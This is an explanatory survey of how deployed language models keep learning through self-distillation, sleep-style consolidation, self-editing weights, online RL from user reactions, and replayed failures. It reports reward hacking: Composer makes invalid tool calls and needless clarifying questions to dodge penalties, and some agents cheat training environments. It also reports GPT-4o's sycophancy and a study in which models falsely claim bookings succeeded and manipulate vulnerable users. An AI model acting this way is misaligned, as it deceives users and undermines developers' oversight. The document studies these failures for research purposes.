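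Extracting lessons from the traces was essential. Putting raw Sokoban traces in the context raised the success rate to only 10.9%, and training them into the weights left it at 7.8%, barely above where it started. The lessons also had to suit the model. The 1.7-billion-weight model reached 31.1% on Frozen Lake with lessons from its own games, but only 22.7% with lessons from the larger model. This seems to conflict with the finding in *Learning on the Job* that experience kept its value when a different model used it, though the tasks were very different.

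On-policy training preserved the model's score on a separate test of following instructions, while training on responses written by the teacher lowered it. Shenfeld and colleagues would predict this result, but it comes from only one test of abilities the model already had.

The games are also much simpler than any job. With the start and goal in opposite corners, as in the game's original rules, a 3-by-3 grid with two holes has at most 21 layouts. The 128 test maps must therefore include many repeats, and the model had probably seen most of the layouts during training rounds of 1,280 or 6,400 games. Sokoban is a fairer test of whether the lessons carry over, and the trained model still failed at it almost four times out of five after the first round.

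### Updating a model while it is running

The system in *CLaaS* updates the model much more often. The agent sends its requests to an ordinary chat server, which stores each finished rollout and its reward in a buffer. A second chip keeps drawing rollouts from the buffer to train an adapter. The server loads each new version of the adapter without stopping.

Because a deployed agent gets only one attempt at each task, the system uses every rollout for several updates before deleting it. With one RL method, performance improved as the system kept rollouts for longer, up to 25 updates. At 50, the rollouts came from such an outdated version of the model that training became unstable.

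The test used Qwen3-8B and 100 scenarios in five groups of 20. In each scenario, Qwen3-8B had instructions containing several complicated rules, and another model tried to talk it into breaking them, changing tactics as Qwen3-8B improved. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B kept to its rules, averaged over nine trials.

| Method | On groups it hadn't reached yet | Points lost on earlier groups | On all groups at the end |
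|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2% |
| Earlier examples in context | 28.3% | 8.9 | 24.1% |
| PPO, an RL method | 37.6% | 5.4 | 49.0% |
| REINFORCE++, an RL method | 37.0% | 8.3 | 43.9% |
| SDPO, a self-distillation method | 61.2% | 4.2 | 75.2% |

The first column of results is the most informative because the model had trained on every scenario by the end. Self-distillation more than doubled the model's success on new scenarios after it had seen at most 80 others, which is very little data for RL. However, self-distillation learned from feedback in words, while the other two methods got only a score. All the scenarios were also of one kind, and "forgetting" here means getting worse at earlier attacks, so we can't tell from these results whether the model also got worse at other tasks, such as writing code. A program judged every attempt, and real users seldom provide such clear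 feedback.

### Google's sleep framework

Another approach, from researchers at Google, changes the structure of the model. It builds on their earlier idea of Nested Learning, which treats a network as a set of parts that update at different speeds. An ordinary language model has only two speeds. The attention layers respond to every new token but lose what they took in when the session ends, and the other layers never change after training. The researchers' architecture, called Hope, adds blocks that update at speeds in between. One block might update every 1,000 steps and the next every 10,000, so the first adapts quickly and the second remembers for longer.

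A fast block still overwrites its old contents eventually. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, propose that the model should periodically stop taking in new data and move those contents somewhere safer. The first stage of this "sleep" is consolidation:

1. The system calculates the fast block's next update but doesn't apply it yet.
2. It adds a small adapter to the slower block.
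3. The teacher is the model as it was before the update. The student has the updated fast block and the new adapter.
4. The system trains only the adapter, until the student behaves like the teacher on text that the two of them generate.
5. It applies the update and clears any older adapters from the fast block.

This is also self-distillation, but the teacher's extra information is in a fast block instead of a note. Because the older weights in the slow block stay fixed, the new memory is less likely to overwrite them. But every sleep needs a new adapter. The developer would reserve space for these adapters in advance, and a model that kept learning for years would presumably run out.

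In the second stage, dreaming, the model writes practice material about what it has recently learned. It mixes in randomly chosen parts of the network to encourage unusual connections. The system keeps the most promising pieces, trains a separate copy of the model on each, and rewards the model for material that improved its copy. This requires a test of whether a copy improved. Behrouz and colleagues adapted this stage from SEAL, an earlier method in which a model writes its own training data.

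They tested the whole process by having models learn from short passages and then answer questions with the passages removed.

| Method | After one passage | After 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Training on the passage itself | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| Full sleep | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from dreaming, and the full system beats SEAL by only two or three points. On a set of visual puzzles, a model with a billion weights solved 80% after sleep, compared with 72.5% for SEAL and 10% for test-time training, but the test had only eight puzzles.

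The best evidence for consolidation comes from translation. Models learned Manchu and Kalamang, a language of New Guinea, one after the other. Models that had the material only in context lost most of their gains when they learned the two languages in sequence. Hope with three stages of consolidation did nearly as well with both as when it learned each language separately. Consolidation also raised Qwen3-8B's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, from 73.8% to 79.2%, while ordinary RL reached 76.4%.

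*The sleep framework*, an October 2026 blog post from Google Research, presents the method as a way for models to continuously take in new facts. The experiments don't yet show this, since they used 200 passages, fewer than many agents read in a day.

### A model that edits its own weights

The most unusual proposal is for a model to edit its own weights without training. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment mentioned earlier, in which a model improved its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems. The model, from the Qwen3.5 family, could inspect its weights, write code to change them, and compare its answers before and after. The software blocked any attempt to run ordinary training.

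In the winning edit, the model added 0.5 to one type of setting in all 48 layers that had it, and fewer of its answers then ran past the length limit. In one diagnosis with a short limit, 80.5% of its answers had hit the limit, but 96% of those it finished were correct. So the model seems to have learned to finish more often rather than to do harder mathematics.

Fan and colleagues emphasise that the model in use only got better over eight sessions. It withdrew its edits in five of them, and the other three brought gains of 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, in that order. But each session started afresh, so each new edit replaced the last. If those three sessions had happened in reverse order, the model in use would have got worse with each session after the first.

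The model could also repair a damaged copy of itself. The researchers filled eight rows of one matrix with random noise, which cut the copy's accuracy to zero. The model found the matrix, capped its extreme values and raised accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for an undamaged model. The same repair raised the copy's score on six image benchmarks from 7.3% to 70.2%. The diagnosis is impressive, but one weight was 1,397 times larger than the typical weight in its matrix, which made the fault much easier to spot than a missing fact about a customer's database would be.

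The experiment therefore tested whether a model can find and fix a fault in itself, using graded mathematics problems as evidence. It didn't test whether a model can write a new fact, a user's preference or a skill into its weights, or whether edits can build on each other. One advantage is that each edit is a short program, so a person can read and undo it.

### From small models to millions of users

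None of these experiments used a frontier model or followed real users for months. The largest model had 27 billion weights, while Xiaomi's has about a trillion. The experiments used games, exam questions and simulated attackers instead of real customers. Large developers may have run bigger tests without publishing them. Even if the methods work as well at a larger scale, a developer still has to decide how many versions of the model to run.

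One shared model is efficient to run because a chip can read the weights once and use them for many users. An 8-billion-weight model takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and the chip has to read all of it to produce each user's next token. A chip that reads 3.2 terabytes a second does this in 5 milliseconds, which gives one user 200 tokens a second. If it uses each reading to produce one token for each of 64 users, it can produce roughly 12,800 tokens a second in total.

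If each of those users had a separate copy, the chip would have to read 1,024 gigabytes to produce the same 64 tokens. That would take 64 times as long, and holding the copies would require 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. For a million users, the developer would have to store 16 petabytes.

Adapters make this much more practical. If each user's adapter is 0.5% of the size of the model, each one takes up 80 megabytes, and 64 of them add about 5 gigabytes to the 16 that the chip reads anyway. The server also has to do each adapter's calculations separately and fetch the right adapter when its user connects. But the developer can erase what the model learned from a user by deleting one file, which restores some of the advantage of notes.

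Training takes more computation than storage. *CLaaS* used one Nvidia H100 chip to run the model and another to train it, for a single stream of 100 scenarios. Every update also makes the stored keys and values for earlier text out of date, because the old weights produced them. The server must then either reprocess a long history or continue with keys and values that no longer quite match the model.

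A developer could reduce these costs by training one adapter for each company instead of each employee, or by updating a single model for everyone. Serving a single model costs the same as it does today, and the cost of training is spread over every customer. But if the agent learned from one company to start the database first, it would do so everywhere, including at companies whose tests don't use a database.

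## Reinforcement learning from users' reactions

A developer that updates one model for everybody needs a training signal that many users produce without extra effort, such as their reactions to the model's output. For example, a programmer accepts a suggestion or keeps typing, and keeps an agent's edit or undoes it. In online RL, the developer releases a new version of the model, collects users' reactions to it and uses them to train the next version. Cursor has published accounts of doing this for its autocomplete model, Tab, and its coding agent, Composer.

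### Cursor Tab and the 25% rule

Each time a programmer types or moves the cursor, Tab tries to predict her next edit, and she can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Often nobody could predict that edit, and a wrong suggestion distracts her. So the model has to learn when to suggest nothing as well as what to suggest.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), explain how a single reward can teach both. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and silence earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing it is:

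0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive exactly when *p* is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, so the model should show it. One with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so silence is better. Cursor could set any other threshold *t* by using rewards of 1 − *t* and −*t*. (The reward in the real system is more complicated, because it also takes account of the size of the suggestion and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.)

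GitHub's Copilot, a competing product, handled the same problem in 2022 with a separate filter. A small statistical model computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead trained the model that makes the suggestions, which already represents the code in much more detail.

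The training uses a policy gradient, a standard way to calculate how to change the weights to increase the average reward:

gradient = average of [ reward × ∇ log π(suggestion | code) ]

The last term is the direction in which to move the weights to make that suggestion more likely, and a negative reward reverses it. The formula requires on-policy data, so Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh reactions after every update. Cursor handles over 400 million requests a day, so each cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours covers roughly 25 to 33 million.

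According to Cursor, the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, then, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected fewer. If the old acceptance rate was 30%, for instance, then 100 old suggestions produced 30 acceptances and 70 rejections, while the 79 that replaced them produced about 30 acceptances and 49 rejections. Having fewer unwanted suggestions helps programmers concentrate, but the model seems mostly to have learned when not to make a suggestion, rather than how to write code that it couldn't write before.

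### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer does longer jobs than Tab, such as changing several files and running the tests. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding environments, and in March 2026 it described adding live use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, argue that a developer can copy a programmer's computer fairly well but has much more trouble copying the programmer. Live use provides real ones. Each cycle has five steps:

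1. The editor records how users respond to the current version, over billions of tokens of interaction.
2. Cursor's software turns those responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all of the model's weights.
4. The new version takes a set of tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench.
5. If the tests reveal no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so the data stays on-policy or nearly so. The rewards are still noisy, and training needs large batches to make progress.

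Cursor checked the result with an A/B test, in which some users get one version and the rest get another. For Composer 1.5, online RL made the agent's edits 2.28% more likely to persist in the codebase and dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less likely. It also cut latency, the time users wait for a response, by 10.3%. Cursor doesn't give the starting rates, the number of users or how many updates this took.

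The first two effects are small enough that it takes a lot of data to see them. Suppose 70% of edits persisted before the change. A relative increase of 2.28% raises that to 71.6%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each arm of the test needs this many sessions, with one edit in each:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.716 × 0.284) / 0.016² ≈ 13,000

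With a starting rate of 50%, the number would be about 30,000, and with 90% it would be about 3,000. A company of Cursor's size can easily collect that much data, but it would have much more difficulty judging a single update. If 20 updates contributed equally to the improvement, each would account for a twentieth of the difference, and detecting that would take 400 times as many sessions, or about five million in each arm. So the tests in the fourth step may catch an update that does serious damage, but Cursor probably can't tell whether any particular update helped its users.

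### Two exploits in live training

Jackson and colleagues describe two ways in which Composer learned to game its reward.

The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call. If Composer has a 20% chance of success on a task, and the reward is +1 for success and −1 for failure, attempting the task earns −0.6 on average. Deliberately making an invalid call avoids the penalty because the example is removed from training. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

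In the second, less obvious exploit, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't be penalized for a bad edit if it only asked a question. Asking is sensible when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too often, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through its monitoring and changed the reward.

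Both exploits worked because the model could avoid a penalty by not doing the job. Tab's reward also lets the model avoid a penalty by staying silent, but this is deliberate because the programmer hasn't asked for anything. Composer's users have asked for work, so the developer has to penalize the model for avoiding it.

### Learning from corrections

A reward measures how well a model did but doesn't show what it should have done. Programmers often show this by fixing the code themselves. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses those fixes to train the autocomplete model in CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding product. When the model makes a suggestion, the system records the code before and after the cursor. Once the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, the system takes whatever is now between those two parts as the right answer. Another language model trims this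 to the piece that would have been useful at the time, and further checks remove faulty code and passwords. The autocomplete model then learns to imitate the answer, so this is supervised fine-tuning rather than RL.

Over five months, the acceptance rate among developers at Tencent Cloud rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among outside users, the rate was 37.55% for a model trained this way and 25.01% for one trained only on ordinary human data. As with Tab, the acceptance rate makes the improvement look larger than it is. The share of all code that came from the model rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3% inside the company and from 36.05% to 40.58% outside.

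The five-month rise also doesn't show how capability grows with experience, because the main experiments used a fixed set of 50,000 examples and the team spent those months improving how it extracted and selected them. A separate test varied the number of Python examples from 30,000 to 200,000. The model's BLEU score, which measures how much its text overlaps with a reference answer, kept improving with no sign of levelling off, apart from a few irregular points. This is encouraging evidence that capability scales with experience, but the test covers less than a sevenfold increase in one programming language, and overlap with a reference is a crude measure of good code.

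Some users correct an agent in words. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) train an agent on the "next state", meaning whatever follows its action, such as a user's reply, a test result or an error message. A judge model reads the action and the next state, then votes several times on whether the action was good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0). The majority vote is the reward. If the next state also explains what to do differently, as in "you should have checked the file first", the judge condenses it into a hint. Self-distillation then trains the agent to act as it would with the hint, even when the hint isn't in its prompt.

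The two signals work well together because every turn the judge assesses gets a score, while hints are rarer but can correct individual tokens. A vague hint can make training unstable by pushing the model toward words it would hardly ever use. The system therefore generates several hints, chooses the one that best matches the model's own likely next words, and limits the size of each correction.

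Wang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated users. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The table gives the average number of sessions before the model's first response satisfied the user three times in a row.

| Method | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each user |
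|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, the memory system described earlier | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee, another memory system | 14.9 | 15.1 |

For a single user, changing the weights was no faster than keeping notes. Changing the weights was faster when users shared a model, perhaps because learning one preference made the others easier to learn. But the preferences were very simple. The teaching assistant was satisfied with any response of at least 100 tokens, and the teacher looked for phrases such as "well done!". Users who wanted opposite things would be a harder test of a shared model.

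### Learning from real conversations

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a judge. Their method relies on the fact that a model often understands its mistake once it has read the user's next message. They call the method SDPO, like the self-distillation method in the *CLaaS* experiment, and apply it to ordinary conversations. Suppose a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, the model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that she wanted only yes or no. The system shows the model her complaint and recalculates the probability of each token in the original reply. For token *yᵢ*, the training signal is:

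*Aᵢ* = log [ π(*yᵢ* | *x*, *o*, *y*<*i*) / π(*yᵢ* | *x*, *y*<*i*) ]

Here *x* is the conversation so far, *o* is the user's next message, and *y*<*i* is the reply up to that point. If the complaint cuts the probability of continuing after "YES" from 0.6 to 0.06, the signal is log 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes the extra words less likely. If the user changes the subject, the probabilities barely move, so the model correctly learns almost nothing.

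They trained several models on real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. One used 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset selected because users had reacted to the answers, and another used 14,000 chosen at random. Each set contained about 50,000 user reactions.

| Test of Qwen3-8B | Before | After selected chats | After random chats |
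|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, general quality of answers | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard, mathematics and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, but they come from real users, and training on the selected chats improved every score. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3-4B on users' reactions, its AlpacaEval score rose from 37.9 to 46.1. Training it to imitate GPT's answers lowered the score to 18.9, so the gains don't come from copying those answers. However, learning from the reactions also lowered Qwen3-4B's score on mathematics and coding from 9.0 to 7.8. The users were reacting to another company's older models, so the experiment doesn't show how fast a model would improve from reactions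 to its own answers.

Another difficulty is that one message can ask for several things. Suppose a user asks for a 100-word explanation of vaccines, then replies that the answer is too long and gets a date wrong, suggests a cooking analogy, and asks for a poem about her cat. Exceeding the word limit and getting a date wrong are faults in any answer to the original request, so the model should learn to avoid them in general. The cooking analogy is a matter of taste, and the poem is unrelated to the quality of the explanation.

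In *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (August 2026), Li, Pan and colleagues have the model split each user message into parts before it trains, and label each part as a necessary correction, an optional refinement or neither. One adapter learns the necessary corrections through self-distillation, with a second term in the objective that keeps it close to the original model. Another adapter reads the first one's answer and either leaves it unchanged or proposes a refinement. Parts labeled as neither produce no update.

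On MemoryBench, a set of tasks with simulated feedback, this method raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while SDPO raised it only to 49.6. It raised a 14-billion-weight Mistral model's score from 49.8 to 53.2, but only to 51.1 when a single adapter learned both the corrections and the refinements. So part of the gain came from deciding how widely each lesson should apply.

Real feedback helped less, raising the Mistral model's win rate against the original answers in real conversations by only about one percentage point. Li and colleagues had a stronger model assess the feedback, and it found fully usable feedback for 97.0% of the simulated tasks but only 50.4% of the real ones. Experiments with simulated users, including those in *OpenClaw-RL*, therefore probably overstate how much a developer can learn from each message. In the real conversations used to train Qwen3-8B, just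 19.4% of the parts were necessary corrections, so most of what users wrote gave the developer no reason to change the model for everyone.

### Do users' reactions measure quality?

All these methods assume that users react more favorably to better work. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that showed how this assumption can fail. The model became sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

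OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought users' ratings had probably made the problem worse by favouring agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't measure how much each change contributed.

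Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users and completed the release on 25 April. Two days later it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

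The A/B test failed because it relied on much the same evidence as the reward. If users reward flattery during training, they'll probably like it in an A/B test too. Cursor's test may have a milder version of this problem, because a fall in dissatisfied messages could mean that Composer had learned to avoid provoking complaints. Whether an edit persists is better evidence, since the programmer has to keep working with the code.

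OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought it was risky to include thumbs-up data at all. A thumbs-down seems more useful, and OpenAI says it usually means something went wrong.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already reported much worse behaviour from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model had to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users reacted badly when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded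 or to talk the user out of the trip.

In another setting, the model gave advice to people tempted by things such as drugs or violence. Even when only 2% of users would reward the model for encouraging them, it learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Average approval would hide this behaviour. If approval among that 2% rose from 30% to 90% and nobody else's changed, overall approval would rise by 1.2 percentage points, and the manipulation would look like an improvement in an A/B test.

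Williams and colleagues also tried two remedies. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

The simulation made vulnerable users easy to identify because their descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It also used a small, older model, so its results are weak evidence of how often current products manipulate people. But the incentive to manipulate comes from the reward rather than from a weakness of that model, and a more capable model might be better at exploiting the reward.

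### When users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities to exploit its reward, but argue that the exploits are harder to get away with. In a simulator, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their work done and complain when it isn't, so each exploit becomes something like a bug report.

Composer 2.5's training in simulated environments provides some support. Cursor created tasks by deleting a feature from a codebase and asking the model to rebuild it. In one case, the model recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache. In another, it decompiled Java files to reconstruct an outside company's programming interface. Both were cheating on the exercise, but a customer who needed the feature might have been pleased with either. Real work also removes the problem of models recognising a simulation. In Sequoia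 Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that models can sometimes tell when an environment is fake, and then try tricks to get a better reward.

The ways Composer exploited its reward fit the argument less well. Needless questions presumably annoyed users, but the reward didn't reflect this, and Cursor discovered the problem by monitoring how often the model edited code. Jackson and colleagues' claim depends on the reward capturing what users want, which is hard to achieve.

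Cursor's argument is strongest when a user can quickly see that something has failed and the system counts her reaction. Composer's users usually respond within an hour of a suggested edit. If a new function crashes the first time a user runs it, she will undo the edit or complain, and the model's reward falls. If the function works but contains a security hole, the edit persists and counts as a success. Code that persists may also be a quick fix the programmer meant to replace, as Dong, Liang and colleagues acknowledge.

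The argument fails in the booking experiment because the traveller rates the conversation long before she can see the error. It fails for a different reason in the GPT-4o case, where users could read the flattery and some of them liked it. More feedback of the same kind wouldn't correct either problem.

Cursor expects future agents to work in the background for hours between messages from users. It thinks feedback will be less frequent but clearer, because users will judge a finished task instead of a single edit. That should make it harder for an agent to avoid bad feedback by asking needless questions. But longer jobs involve more steps that users never see.

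## Turning logged failures into new training environments

Online RL gets only one attempt from each live session, and it exposes users to a new version's mistakes. A developer can avoid both problems and still learn from deployment by using it only to find out what the model is bad at. The developer then builds a copy of the situation in which the model failed and trains the model in that copy.

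Suppose a shop charges a customer twice by mistake. An employee asks the shop's AI agent to refund the extra payment, and the agent refunds both. The employee notices, cancels one of the refunds and complains. The model's developer wants the next version to get this right, at this shop and elsewhere.

### From a failed session to a training task

The developer first has to find the failed session. Complaints, undone actions and error messages are clues, but they don't always show whose fault the failure was. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) points out that when the only record is pass or fail, a server crash looks the same as a mistake by the agent. Its training system ignores attempts that the server ruined, but counts a crash as a failure if the agent caused it, for instance by writing an infinite loop. When an agent can run any code, the system has no exact way to tell whether the agent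 or the server caused a crash.

Next, the developer groups failures by cause, so that it can train on a general weakness and not just on one shop's mishap. *Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replayed agents on nine public benchmarks, collected 177,700 tool responses, and sorted the 24,510 errors among them into eight families by what they looked like. But similar errors can have different causes, and a double refund produces no error message. *TRACE* (2026) instead looks for the capabilities that an agent lacks, builds an environment to practise each one, and trains a separate adapter there with RL. In the refund example, the missing capability might be checking which payments a request covers before acting.

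The survey *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a piece of digital work as including the task and its constraints, a workspace of linked files and applications, and evidence that verifies the outcome. To rebuild the situation here, the developer needs an order database with two identical charges, a payment tool that responds like the real one, the shop's refund policy, and a simulated employee who can answer if the agent asks which payment to refund.

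The developer then writes a check for success, which should require exactly one refund of the right amount and no other changes. A check that required only a refund would reward the mistake the developer wants to correct.

Several agents then attempt the task. If they all fail, the task may be impossible, perhaps because the imitation payment tool can't refund a single charge. If the current model always succeeds, it has nothing to learn from the task. *HERA* (2026) deals with agents that should decline impossible tasks. It adds a batch of new environments only if the current agent wrongly attempts at least two of the batch's five impossible tasks, and only after a review has ruled out faults in the tasks themselves. *HERA* diagnoses failures in training, but a developer could apply the same rule to rebuilt customer sessions.

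After that, the refund task can join an ordinary RL run, but the copy has to run reliably. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which tools failed at random while a 3-billion-parameter model was training. The model tolerated occasional failures, but when 10% of calls failed, it learned more slowly and did worse even on tests where every tool worked.

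### How DeepSeek replays failures

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) describes how DeepSeek turns logged failures into training environments. Its employees and outside partners use its latest model in their routine work and can volunteer records of their sessions. DeepSeek builds imitation tools that copy the formats and rules of the software in those records. Employees also submit cases where the model failed. DeepSeek's training pipeline recreates the tools, the way the user interacted with the model and the conditions of the failure, so that the model can try again during reinforcement learning.

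For coding, DeepSeek keeps sessions in which the task was very complex or the model did badly, and a series of agents turns them into training tasks. One agent confirms that the project runs in a container, picks a point in the session to start from, and decides what the tests should cover. Another prepares the container and removes anything that gives away the solution. Several more attempt the task, an inspector reviews the task and the attempts, and a repair agent fixes errors or adjusts the difficulty. DeepSeek also trains the model to build better tasks by rewarding it for ones that are correct and hard.

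The traces are real, but they come from volunteers, many of them employees of an AI company, whose work may not resemble that of ordinary customers. DeepSeek doesn't say how many sessions it received, how many became environments, or how many coding tasks came from each of its two sources, sessions and public GitHub repositories.

The size of the effect is also unclear. DeepSeek left its training methods unchanged and credits "essentially all" of the gains from post-training to better data and environments. That is good evidence that tasks matter, but the claim covers the whole pipeline, not just the replayed failures, and DeepSeek reports no comparison with a model trained without them.

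### Environments built without users' sessions

Other pipelines produce similar environments without any record of a user's session. *ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from a plain-language request, such as one for ten email tasks of medium difficulty. Language models turn the request into a task, tools, data and a scoring rule, then check the result. If the result fails, the system tries again up to three times.

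ClawEnvKit made 1,040 environments in 18 hours for $80 in model fees, or about 8 cents each. A person would need around two hours to make one. The price is low partly because the system asks a language model whether each task is solvable instead of having an agent attempt it. Li and colleagues only tested agents in the environments, so it's unclear how much a model would learn from training in them.

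*CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu et al., 2026) checks its computer-use tasks more thoroughly. One agent builds the starting state and a correctly finished state. A second agent writes the reward code without seeing how the first built those states. An agent that did both jobs would tend to check its own construction steps instead of the task. The reward has to be 0 for the starting state and 1 for the finished one. Other models then vote on the quality of each task, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempts it.

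The vote removed about 3,100 tasks and the attempts removed another 1,278, leaving 32,112, or 88%. This figure excludes tasks that failed during construction, so the overall yield was lower. After training on about a third of the tasks, the larger of two Qwen3.5 models scored 72.6% on a corrected version of OSWorld, up from 62.2%. It gained only two points on WebArena, whose websites were not in the training set.

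Wang and colleagues used a US government database of occupations and Anthropic's statistics on software use to choose which software to imitate. Those statistics give some indication of demand, but they don't include what went wrong in anyone's session.

Xiaomi builds coding tasks from GitHub, existing programs, written specifications, and requests its employees contributed from their daily work. For office tasks, it combines real files with imitation software. *MiMo-V2.6* doesn't describe using customers' traces.

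Xiaomi's checks are unusually demanding. An agent attempts each coding task four times, and an auditing agent looks for attempts where the reward seems wrong. Where a known solution exists, Xiaomi reruns the tests eight times to catch unstable results. A "hack agent" then searches for ways to cheat, and Xiaomi keeps repairing the environments until the agent finds none. Xiaomi does this because an agent assigned to fix a bug in pytest, a testing tool, had installed a newer release and looked for the fix there.

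| Pipeline | Real deployment traces? | Output | Reported yield or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | Yes, from volunteers | Not given | None |
| *MiMo-V2.6* | None described | Thousands of environments for office work; coding total not given | None |
| CUA-GYM (Wang and colleagues) | No | 32,112 tasks in 110 applications | 88% passed the final filters |
| ClawEnvKit (Li and colleagues) | No | 1,040 environments | $80 and 18 hours |

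### How many environments could a million sessions yield?

None of these sources reports what share of real failures a developer can rebuild. The percentages below are made up to illustrate how quickly the number of usable failures can shrink.

| Stage | Share kept | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | – | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged as failures | 5% | 50,000 |
| Rebuilt as environments | 20% | 10,000 |
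| Passed the checks | 30% | 3,000 |

That leaves 3,000 environments before the developer removes duplicates. Xiaomi's RL run used 1,568 tasks in each step, so 3,000 environments would be enough for less than two steps. Thirty steps without repeating a task would need about 47,000 environments, which would take nearly 16 million sessions to produce. A popular product could easily have that many sessions, so traffic probably doesn't limit a large developer.

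Rebuilding loses the most failures in this example, 40,000 of the 50,000. But even perfect rebuilding would multiply the output by only five, a one-time gain. The 30% pass rate might be too low, given that 88% of CUA-GYM's tasks passed its final filters. However, Wang and colleagues could choose tasks that were easy to check, while a developer using logs has to work with whatever failures occur.

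After those improvements, growth depends on finding new kinds of failure. Suppose the first 3,000 environments cover 600 distinct weaknesses, and the next 3,000 add only 100 more. That doubles the number of environments but adds much less for the model to learn. A better model also fails less often. If the flagged share fell from 5% to 1%, the same million sessions would yield 600 environments, unless users started bringing harder work. The developer could make variants of old failures, such as a refund in another currency, but each variant would probably teach less than a new kind of failure. The supply of new failures seems the most likely limit on growth in the long run.

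The developer also has to pay for the attempts. Xiaomi's rollouts averaged well over 100,000 tokens, so 16 attempts at one task use about 2 million. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, that would cost about $2, or roughly 25 times what ClawEnvKit spent per environment.

### What the copy gains and loses

A copy of the environment lets the model attempt the same problem repeatedly, even for some work that otherwise couldn't be replayed. The model can refund the wrong payment thousands of times without costing anyone money. The developer can also replace names and card numbers with invented ones before training, though it still needs the right to use the session.

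The copy mainly loses details of the user's real situation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their imitation applications leave out logins, connections to outside services, network delays and rare server failures. Such details can cause a failure. For example, the shop's agent may have issued a second refund because the payment system was slow to confirm the first. If the copy confirms every refund instantly, it removes the cause of the failure, and the model will learn nothing about it. Li and colleagues also warn that an agent may do well on imitation services by exploiting how predictable they are.

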